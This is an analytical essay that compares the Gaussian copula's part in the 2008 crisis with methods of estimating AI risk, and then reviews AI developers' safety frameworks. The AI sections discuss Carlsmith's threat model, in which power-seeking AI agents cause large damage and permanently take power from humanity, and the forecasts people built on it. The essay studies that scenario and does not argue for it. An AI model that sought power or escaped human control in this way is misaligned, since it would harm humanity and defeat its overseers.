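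Wilmott also dislikes models that depend on correlations between companies, but he thinks they are only part of the problem. His *Copulas and Cults*, a blog post about Salmon's article, puts more weight on poor university courses and on people in finance copying one another. It also claims that the copula is not robust to changes in its assumptions, while the Black-Scholes model for options is. Wilmott refused to explain this claim and told his readers to test it themselves.

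One simple test of the models' fragility is to raise each one's main input by a tenth. Raising a share's volatility from 20 to 22 percent increases the Black-Scholes price of a one-year option to buy the share at today's price by about 10 percent. For a large pool of loans that each have a 5 percent chance of default, raising the copula's correlation from 0.10 to 0.11 increases the estimated chance of losing more than a fifth of the pool by nearly 40 percent. This comparison supports Wilmott, but if the option only lets its owner buy the share at one and a half times today's price, the same change in volatility raises the option's price by almost 80 percent. Much of the copula's fragility therefore comes from using it to value protection against rare events, which is hard with any formula. Wilmott may have been thinking of other assumptions, such as the one that traders can adjust their hedges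 continuously.

### Li's defence

Li has never claimed that the formula was perfect. He worried that few people understood it, and he told Whitehouse in 2005 that the greatest danger came "when people believe everything coming out of it". He also said that nobody had a better model yet. He defended the formula more fully in *Copulas, credit portfolios, and the broken heart syndrome* (Puccetti and Scherer, 2018), a long interview about his career.

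In the interview Li says he "wasn't specifically advocating the Gaussian copula". He had offered a general framework, and one of the examples in his paper used a different copula. He recalls that quants at Lehman Brothers promoted the t copula for a couple of years, but users found that it made little difference to the value of CDO tranches. Others proposed many more alternatives, but none replaced the Gaussian.

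The remark about the t copula can be reconciled with the earlier calculation in which a t copula cut the largest possible AAA tranche from 73 percent of a CDO to 50 or even 30 percent. A trading desk adjusts each model until it matches the market prices of the index tranches, after which the two copulas will give similar values for similar tranches. The rating agencies had no such prices to match for mortgage securities, so the choice of copula could make a large difference to their answers.

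Li says that base correlation partly makes up for the formula's lack of tail dependence, because banks use higher correlations for the senior tranches. This answer has the same problem, since it works only where the tranches have market prices. Li also justifies the bell curve by pointing out that most financial theory assumes normally distributed returns. That explains the choice, but research has found that companies' asset values reach extremes together too often for normal dependence to describe them well.

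Li's experience shows what a well-informed user could do. When the model failed to match some European tranche prices in 2005, he asked whether the model or the market was wrong. He suggested that a trader in London sell protection on the equity tranche and buy it on the mezzanine, the same kind of position on which hedge funds had lost heavily. By his account, the trader made more than $10 million within days.

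Knowing more about subprime mortgages did less good. Li had moved to that field a few years before the crisis, and his team found that new loans were defaulting three to five times as often as older ones, and some even more often. If that continued, the securities in the main subprime index were worth 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, but they were still trading at close to full price. Li says only a small group knew this, and that good modellers could not always get their message to the top. He cites UBS, which employed one of Wall Street's highest-ranked mortgage analysts and still had some of the largest losses. Li was recalling this more than ten years later, but if his account is accurate, the vital information was a default rate that his team could see without any copula.

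### A good tool in careless hands

The Economist's *In defense of the Gaussian copula* (2009) argues that people in finance often misunderstand quants and their models. The writer, who had studied such models for most of a decade and admitted a bias in their favour, thought that understanding a model includes remembering its limits. The article concludes that the copula was useful "under particular conditions", and that its users gave it data from a time when house prices in different places were less correlated than they later became.

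*The Gausian Copula* (2010), a blog post that quotes this conclusion, disagrees with part of it. It asks how users of the copula could have allowed for the instability caused by the Federal Reserve keeping interest rates low for so long. No set of past house prices would have shown them how, so telling users to find better data is only part of the solution.

The phrase "particular conditions" raises a bigger difficulty. The holder of a senior tranche loses money only when ordinary conditions have ended. A model that works well until then may be good enough for valuing an equity tranche, but it leaves out the only circumstances that matter to the senior holder. Salmon similarly wrote that people used the model to convince themselves they had no risk, when they had no risk only 99 percent of the time.

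The Scientific American blog post *The Real, and Simple, Equation That Killed Wall Street* dismisses as "overly simple" the story that clever young people with mathematics fooled everyone else. That is a fair response to Wired's headline, but the formula could still have been one of the causes.

### The reply to MacKenzie and Spears

MacKenzie and Spears reject both the attack on the formula and the idea that its users naively believed in it. They write that Gaussian copula models had no "unitary, intrinsic effects", only effects in combination with the organisations that used them. Their main evidence is the contrast between banks' derivatives departments, where the losses were survivable, and rating agencies, where the same family of models helped create the market for ABS CDOs.

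This contrast shows that the organisation mattered, but it cannot rule out that the formula mattered too, because the formula was the same in both cases. Testing that would require keeping the organisation the same and changing the formula. The calculation with the t copula does this on paper, and changing the formula makes a considerable difference there.

Salmon, O'Neil and the journalist Lisa Pollack replied in 2012 to a draft of the MacKenzie and Spears paper. When the blogger Yves Smith republished O'Neil's article, she summarised Pollack as saying that nobody used the formula to create ABS CDOs or the mortgage securities inside them. If that were so, the formula would have had little to do with the largest losses. Smith herself added that the standard contract for credit default swaps on asset-backed securities dates from June 2005, when ABS CDOs were already well established.

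Smith's argument works only if the formula needs credit default swap prices, as Salmon mistakenly assumed. Standard & Poor's had been applying a Gaussian copula to ABS CDOs since November 2001, using default probabilities taken from ratings. Pollack was right about the mortgage securities and partly right about the banks. Some banks estimated mortgage defaults by judgment and fed the results into a model of the CDO's payments, without using a copula. According to MacKenzie and Spears, others used a Gaussian copula with default probabilities based on ratings, as the agencies did.

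O'Neil accepts that the quants knew the model was flawed, and asks who is responsible when a quant presents a model as a rough sketch and the bank "bets the house" on it. In her experience, quants rarely have any power; traders and salespeople run the bank and take over a model as soon as it becomes useful. Salmon thought managers did not understand the mathematics, but O'Neil says the people in charge usually understand a model well enough to see how to game it. When the model fails, the quants are easy to blame because they have already admitted its faults.

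O'Neil does not entirely excuse the quants. Few of those she knew stood up to their employers, partly because the pay was so good. One reader of her blog, who had decided against a career in finance, compared them to engineers who design propulsion systems for arms manufacturers. He argued that people able to get such jobs know what their employers do and share responsibility for it.

Wilmott has even less sympathy. He says that hundreds of people at his lectures told him they would like to try better methods, but that their banks insisted on some model they had never properly tested. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, had compared this excuse to "I was only following orders", and Wilmott agreed that it was pathetic. That was easier for an independent lecturer to say than for an employee whose unusual hedge might lose money for years. Still, O'Neil and Wilmott are answering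 different questions, because pressure can explain why a quant kept quiet without showing that he had no choice.

### What the users' knowledge proves

MacKenzie and Spears say that other researchers have also failed to find people who accept models unthinkingly. They cite Mars, who found in 1998 that securities analysts adjusted the inputs to their spreadsheets to suit their feeling about a company. Such an analyst plainly does not believe the model blindly, but he does not let it limit his judgment either.

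Some people probably did believe in their models. Wilmott compared the mood at credit conferences to that of a religious revival he had once attended. In the comments below O'Neil's article, Smith wrote that the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, remained convinced that their models were right even after the collapse. Neither example concerns the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, but they make it risky to claim that nobody in finance trusted a model too much.

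Even if every user had seen the faults, their knowledge would rebut only the charge that people made bad trades because they believed the formula. A model can contribute to losses in other ways. The Gaussian copula had advantages that did not depend on anyone thinking it was right. It took little computation, arrangers could game it, and auditors accepted it. It was also hard for outsiders to check, because an investor who wanted to test a AAA rating needed the agency's assumptions, details of the pool and a good deal of skill.

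A year before the crisis, one of the first people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed told them that "the game" was to create highly rated tranches that paid significantly more than bonds with the same ratings. He had noticed that some investors could buy only what the ratings allowed, and his hedge fund profited indirectly from this. He could do so without believing the ratings himself.

It is also harder to stop people from using a bad model when they already distrust it. Publishing the model's faults may stop people who use it because they trust it. But quants had published many of the Gaussian copula's faults by 2006, and banks and rating agencies went on using it. Users' knowledge of the limits therefore counts against them and does little to clear the model.

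### Four kinds of fault

People who argue about whether the model or its users failed often have different faults in mind. The table lists what would count as evidence for each fault and how well the evidence on the Gaussian copula meets that test.

| Fault | What would show it | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in the formula | It gives wrong answers even with accurate inputs, and another formula does better | Good for very safe assets, where the formula makes joint defaults too rare |
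| Bad input | It gives a reasonable answer with better inputs that users could have had at the time | Strong for ABS CDOs, where the default rates and correlations were both too low |
| Use outside its proper domain | It works where people had tested it and fails where they had not | Mixed, because it had trouble with corporate CDOs too |
| Deliberate exploitation | People chose assets because the model understated their risk, and knew that it did | Strong for the choice of assets, weaker for what people knew |

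Any test for a bad input has to consider what users could have known at the time, or it relies on hindsight. The correlation of 0.3 that Standard & Poor's chose in 2001 looked cautious then, but by 2006 there were good reasons to doubt it, so the agency is harder to excuse for keeping the figure than for choosing it.

In 2005, before the crisis, Duffie told Whitehouse that Li deserved recognition, but that the market had adopted the model "wholesale in a way that has overreached its appropriate use". This was milder than the blanket warning he later described to Salmon. Li remembers that every time they met, Duffie said he did not like copulas but had not found a better solution. The lack of a better solution was a reason for a bank to use the copula, but it could also have been a reason to trade less.

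Exploitation is hard to prove because the same behaviour can have innocent motives. Some arrangers who picked the highest-yielding securities with an acceptable rating may have thought they were finding bargains. MacKenzie and Spears conclude that people "quite consciously" exploited the role of models in ratings, and their interviews support this. But an arranger could exploit that role without knowing that the AAA tranche would fail. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch lost tens of billions of dollars on ABS CDOs, which suggests that many people there did not know.

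These faults can also depend on one another. An arranger can game a model only if the model misstates some risk, so any proof of gaming also shows that there was an error, which in this case was mostly in the inputs.

### Would another model have served as well?

The best remaining defence of the formula is that banks and rating agencies could have used a different one. Li points out that people traded options long before Black-Scholes, and credit derivatives in the early 1990s, before his paper. Moody's rated ABS CDOs with its binomial method until 2004. If bankers wanted large AAA tranches and quick profits, they might have found another model that provided them.

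A more sophisticated model would not necessarily have been safer. MacKenzie and Spears give the example of Black-Scholes, which the quants admired. In the 1980s some investors hedged their shares with portfolio insurance, a method based on the model that required them to sell when prices fell. In the crash of October 1987, this selling at least partly caused price movements that are practically impossible under Black-Scholes.

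Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, proposed a different kind of replacement in a talk in Edinburgh in June 2012. He wanted finance to adopt models with fat tails, as weather forecasters had done. Stanley, who was in the audience, objected that the weather does not respond to forecasts. Banks have a reason to game an official model, and they would study a new one as carefully as they had studied the old one.

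But not every model would have suited the banks. Stanley reports that MacKenzie, in a talk at the same event, said Day 1 profits would be much smaller or even impossible to calculate without Gaussian assumptions, because traders would have to allow for many more bad outcomes. This may be too strong, since a bank could fit a fat-tailed model to the same market prices. In ratings, though, strictness clearly mattered. A stricter method had helped keep the market for CDO-squareds small, and a t copula might have done the same for ABS CDOs. An equally lenient replacement for the formula would have changed little, but a stricter one could have prevented some of the losses if the agencies had kept it strict.

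Varma, in *Libor, the Gaussian Copula and the Sociology of Finance*, points to a suggestion in MacKenzie and Spears's 2012 draft that an institution could knowingly use a model that overstates the chance of bad events to make those events less likely. A rating agency that assumed a correlation of 0.8 would have allowed only tiny AAA tranches. CDOs would then have bought fewer BBB securities, and lenders would have found it harder to sell bad loans. But arrangers chose which agencies to pay, so an agency that did this alone would have lost business to its competitors. If all the agencies had done it and it had worked, defaults would have stayed low, and arrangers could have cited that as proof that the model was too strict.

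## How AI risk estimates are built from steps, and where overconfidence enters

Standard & Poor's could find out within a few years how many of the mortgage securities it had rated had defaulted. Forecasters who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI have no such record, because no such catastrophe has happened. One way they can still estimate the risk is by decomposition, which means splitting the catastrophe into steps, judging the probability of each and combining the probabilities. The steps usually depend on one another, as mortgage defaults do.

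### Six steps to 5 percent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such systems, labelled "advanced agents" in the table, might seek power because it helps with almost any goal. The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

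| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced agents | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some agents in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
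| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures are Carlsmith's own judgments, and he defended some more fully than others. He put the chance of a permanent loss of power at only 40 percent because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from ending human control. But he took the 65 percent in the first row from forecasts of AI progress that he did not discuss in the report, and he admitted that he had not thought much about the 95 percent.

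He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip a step, for instance if scientists built an advanced agent out of curiosity. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, in a note that gave no new figures for the premises. Adding just seven percentage points to each premise's probability, with the last capped at 100 percent, is enough to bring the total to 10 percent.

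### Multiplying steps that depend on one another

Carlsmith's calculation rests on a rule of probability. For three steps it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule holds however closely the steps are related. In the three-loan pool with a shared recession, any one borrower has a 10 percent chance of default. Once one borrower has defaulted, a recession is more likely, so a second borrower's chance rises to 32.5 percent. Once two have defaulted, the third's chance is 51.5 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives the correct answer, 1.7 percent. Someone who uses 10 percent each time gets 0.1 percent because the second and third inputs are wrong, not because the formula is.

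A forecaster can easily underestimate AI risk by treating related steps as independent. Suppose there are six steps, and each seems to have a 50 percent chance of happening. The chance of each step is actually 80 percent if governments and companies handle new dangers badly and 20 percent if they handle them well, and the two cases are equally likely. Treating the steps as independent gives a 1.6 percent chance that all six happen. But each step that happens is evidence that the dangers are being handled badly, which raises the chance of the next. The probabilities should therefore be 50, 68, 76, 79, 80 and 80 percent, which multiply to 13 percent.

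A forecaster who gets this right may still err in the same direction at every step. Raising the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises by ten points each, with the last capped at 100 percent, would bring the total to 12.7 percent, and lowering them by ten points each would bring it to 1.6 percent. Unrelated errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If each probability were equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, independently of the others, the total would typically be off by about 2.3 points, and all six errors would go in the same direction only once in 32 times.

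Carlsmith had reason to suspect a shared bias. He wrote that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. When he entered low and high figures for all the premises, his answer ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think that splitting a question into steps lowers the resulting estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". The main example in the online article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from American politics.

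In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each one, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but bettors on prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 percent.

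According to the article, Silver had probably not imagined how strong a candidate Trump would have to be to get that far. He had also included a convention fight, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates beforehand. The article adds that people tend to choose middling probabilities. The markets' 75 percent was roughly equivalent to an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Both figures might have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them.

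Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises against ever using it, but one miss is too little evidence for that. Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, and the article concedes that Silver's initial estimate might not have been wrong. To show that estimates built from steps are usually too low, someone would have to compare many of them with what happened.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that forecasters who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about an even chance. Multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6 percent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps.

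Carlsmith anticipated this problem. In an appendix to his report, he used only three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. Soares's own estimates show a small effect. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. He had guessed that six would give a lower figure, because he doubted that he had fully corrected for the fallacy.

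In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said that some arguments do require several separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought forecasters should choose steps that match the structure of the problem, and make any cause that lies behind several steps a premise of its own. For AI, he thought three steps were close to the minimum: the systems arrive, making them safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. But he accepted that fast progress or general incompetence might link his premises more closely than he had allowed.

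The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the forecaster splits into steps. Soares gave an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers are competent about safety. With probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three, much as Trump did not need to win a fight at the convention.

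*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that forecasters can make the opposite error by listing many separate routes to a disaster and slightly overestimating the chance of each. These overestimates add up, just as small underestimates multiply in a chain of steps. Ten independent routes with a 5 percent chance each give a 40 percent chance that at least one leads to disaster. If the true chance for each is 1 percent, the total should be a little under 10 percent.

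### Finding the disputed step

A forecaster who estimates the total risk directly may still assume, without noticing, that several things have to happen. Splitting the estimate into steps also shows where two people disagree. Soares's estimate is more than 13 times Carlsmith's, and most of the gap comes from two premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
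| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build | 40% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares's estimate would fall from 69 to 13 percent if he accepted Carlsmith's figures for the difficulty of building safe agents and for the permanent loss of power.

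The two men could then argue about evidence. Soares thought that few AI systems could cause $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so there would probably be no warning on that scale. He also expected people to waste any warning they got, because he thought they had wasted the coronavirus pandemic by not banning risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the pandemic example "fairly compelling", but noted that the public had reacted strongly to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He had also been considering changing his figure for the permanent loss of power, because that loss might be more closely tied to the $1 trillion of damage than he had assumed.

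Some of the steps can also be checked early. Well before 2070, people may know whether anyone can build advanced agents and whether such agents have caused damage on that scale. But even several correct forecasts about the early steps would be limited evidence about the last ones.

### Whether the numbers have any basis

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the probabilities themselves, however forecasters combine them. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgment. Car insurers have accident records for similar drivers. Scientists can count thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often a catastrophic one should occur. Neither past cases nor theory can justify a probability for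 a catastrophe caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a forecasting tournament from late 2022 in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on questions such as geopolitics, the median was 0.38 percent.

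Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on elections shows any skill at forecasting AI catastrophe. They also argue that ordinary scoring can't reveal that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that it could take about 100 million forecasts to show that this person does worse than someone who always gives the true probability. They call such exaggeration "empirically undetectable", which is too strong. Someone who checked only the forecasts of exactly 1 percent would find the problem after a few thousand of them, because only about half as many of the events would happen as predicted. The difficulty with AI catastrophe is that there aren't thousands of similar events to check.

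They suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and in parts of the AI safety community a gloomy estimate has become a sign of commitment. Carlsmith saw the same kind of selection among his friends. It would bias the estimate for every step upwards, while Soares thinks the method biases the total downwards. Both could be right, and nobody can measure which effect is larger without outcomes.

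Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", so they should be less sure of this too. Another said it is unclear what an AI risk estimate assumes people will do. An asteroid's path does not depend on human behaviour unless someone tries to divert it, but people create the risk from AI and may also react to it. Carlsmith allowed for such reactions in his figures. He put the chance of $1 trillion of damage no higher than 65 percent partly because he expected people to see warnings first and thought they might respond.

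Splitting an estimate into steps answers only part of this criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their evidence and reasoning, and Carlsmith did so for most of his premises. His explanations let readers replace a figure they dispute, but they do not give him a record of successful forecasts. He wrote that the numbers "should be held very lightly".

### Using ranges instead of single figures

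One way to handle uncertain probabilities is to give each step a range. Alex Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for an AI forecasting contest, and got a best estimate of about 1.6 percent for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates concluded that the true risk was more likely than not below 3 percent and that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is so wide.

A range shows more than a single figure, but the mean still matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 5.9 percent, well above the most likely figure of 1 percent, because the worse possibility contributes 5 percentage points.

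Ranges can also hide an error that several steps share. A computer that picks a value for each step independently will often pair a high value for one with a low value for another, so the results bunch in the middle. When Carlsmith sampled his premises from ranges, the answers spread less widely than his 1 to 40 percent, but he noted that the method missed some of the correlations, so the narrower spread did not mean that he knew more.

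### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cybercrime offers much more data than existential catastrophe. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. The project came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks. Each model combines four quantities:

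annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four figures by a fifth, the expected damage slightly more than doubles, to about $41 million. An expert who exaggerates each figure by a fifth inflates the estimate by the same proportion.

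Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using past cases and intelligence on real attackers. They split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. To estimate what AI adds, they used Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of AI cybersecurity skills. The estimators judged how each part of a risk model would change if attackers had an AI that could do test tasks of a given difficulty. The researchers can therefore update a forecast when AI scores improve, but the forecast depends on how well the tests represent real attacks.

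For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, following a version of the Delphi method for combining expert opinion. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and calculated the damage each time. The researchers combined the results for all the experts, so the final spread reflects both the disagreements between experts and each expert's uncertainty.

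In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. The simulated experts often predicted a smaller effect on these quantities than the humans did. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI, which could mean the language models were overconfident. As with Totem's comparison of banks' prices, pooling the answers would not reveal mistakes that all the simulated experts had learned in training.

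Murray and colleagues describe the general approach in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A related proposal, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), builds on an established method of engineering risk analysis. Assessors follow a workbook to search systematically for hazards and trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards, and they document their reasoning. Like Carlsmith's premises, the documented reasoning helps a critic find the step to dispute, but it does not show that the probability in that step is right.

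Expert review of a model's inputs doesn't show that its predictions are accurate either. Murray and colleagues say in their summary that experts checked the inputs, but they don't mention comparing the models' predictions with later attacks. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now. Checking the predictions against real attacks would be easier than testing Carlsmith's 5 percent, because cyberattacks happen all the time, but the researchers would still need to know how many attacks went unreported and which attackers had used AI. A model that predicted common attacks well could also be badly wrong about a rare attack worse than any on record.

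## What the finance case implies for blaming AI risk methods

The Gaussian copula did most harm where banks' capital requirements or traders' bonuses depended on its output. A AAA rating reduced the capital a bank needed, and a model's valuation determined a trader's bonus. A forecaster's 5 percent chance of AI catastrophe can mislead readers, but it does little other damage unless a company or a regulator acts on it. AI developers and lawmakers wrote their rules without CDOs in mind, so these parallels are inferences.

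### What a release depends on

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes its voluntary safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The July version defines its thresholds mostly in words. One threshold covers AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The policy recommends that a developer whose AI crosses this threshold make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and the policy does not specify what probability of harm would be too high. The company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate.

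OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also relies on judgment. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model can reach one of two levels, High or Critical. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them.

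OpenAI and Anthropic both use some numbers. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Unlike Carlsmith's 5 percent, these figures measure what AI can do and how fast it improves.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally give "a bound on the probability of catastrophe", but the company's current policy requires only the argument, without such a bound.

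These systems can still have the copula's problems even though they don't produce a probability. A AAA rating was also a label, and OpenAI's labels have consequences too. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

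But a company can interpret its own labels more freely than a bank could interpret a capital rule. The 2025 framework told OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release may not have broken this rule, because OpenAI could have specified the safeguards first. OpenAI had also been rewriting the framework since at least August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Still, OpenAI was judging whether it had met its own standard. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader objection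 in its title.

Company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The Basel Committee similarly chose correlations to match the banks' own estimates of their risk. In a May document, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, so its evidence for regulators starts from the same judged levels.

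OpenAI has also proposed a US federal law. According to a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan would require a federal agency, CAISI, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, so no test score would decide by itself whether a company could release a model. The plan also calls for a federal framework similar to SB 315, an Illinois measure on outside audits.

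### A number that may enter the rules

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. OpenAI wants to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

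perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, and n is the number of pieces. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two words in a row, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model's uncertainty is then, on average, the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

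Perplexity could have some of the same problems as implied correlation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Banks had a milder version of this problem when their programs calculated slightly different prices from the same correlation.

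A limit based only on perplexity would also be easy to game. A company close to the limit could make its model more capable without changing its score by improving the model's reasoning but not its text prediction. CDO arrangers did much the same when they chose the highest-yielding securities with a given rating. OpenAI's proposal reduces this danger by combining perplexity with other evaluations and making the first limit depend mainly on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. It leaves open who would enforce the limits.

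### Who chooses the tests

CDO arrangers could choose a rating agency and test a pool on its software, but they could not change the rating scale, whereas AI developers set their own thresholds. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model does not cross the threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define.

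That is a reasonable aim, but making the threshold harder to cross can also delay the first compulsory external review. The policy requires one only when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, and a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses this same threshold. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to ask for a review earlier. Anthropic also lists each revision in a public change log, so critics can at least see what it changed.

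Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no family, romantic or household ties to its staff. Their success also should not depend entirely on working with AI developers, a condition that rating agencies relying on arrangers' fees would have struggled to meet.

OpenAI proposed more internal checks in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. The paper says developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese-language account by Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report,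 and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

OpenAI's guidelines make objecting somebody's job and let one senior leader stop the work, a procedure that the quants who complained about base correlation didn't have. But the people with vetoes work for a company that benefits from finishing the training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

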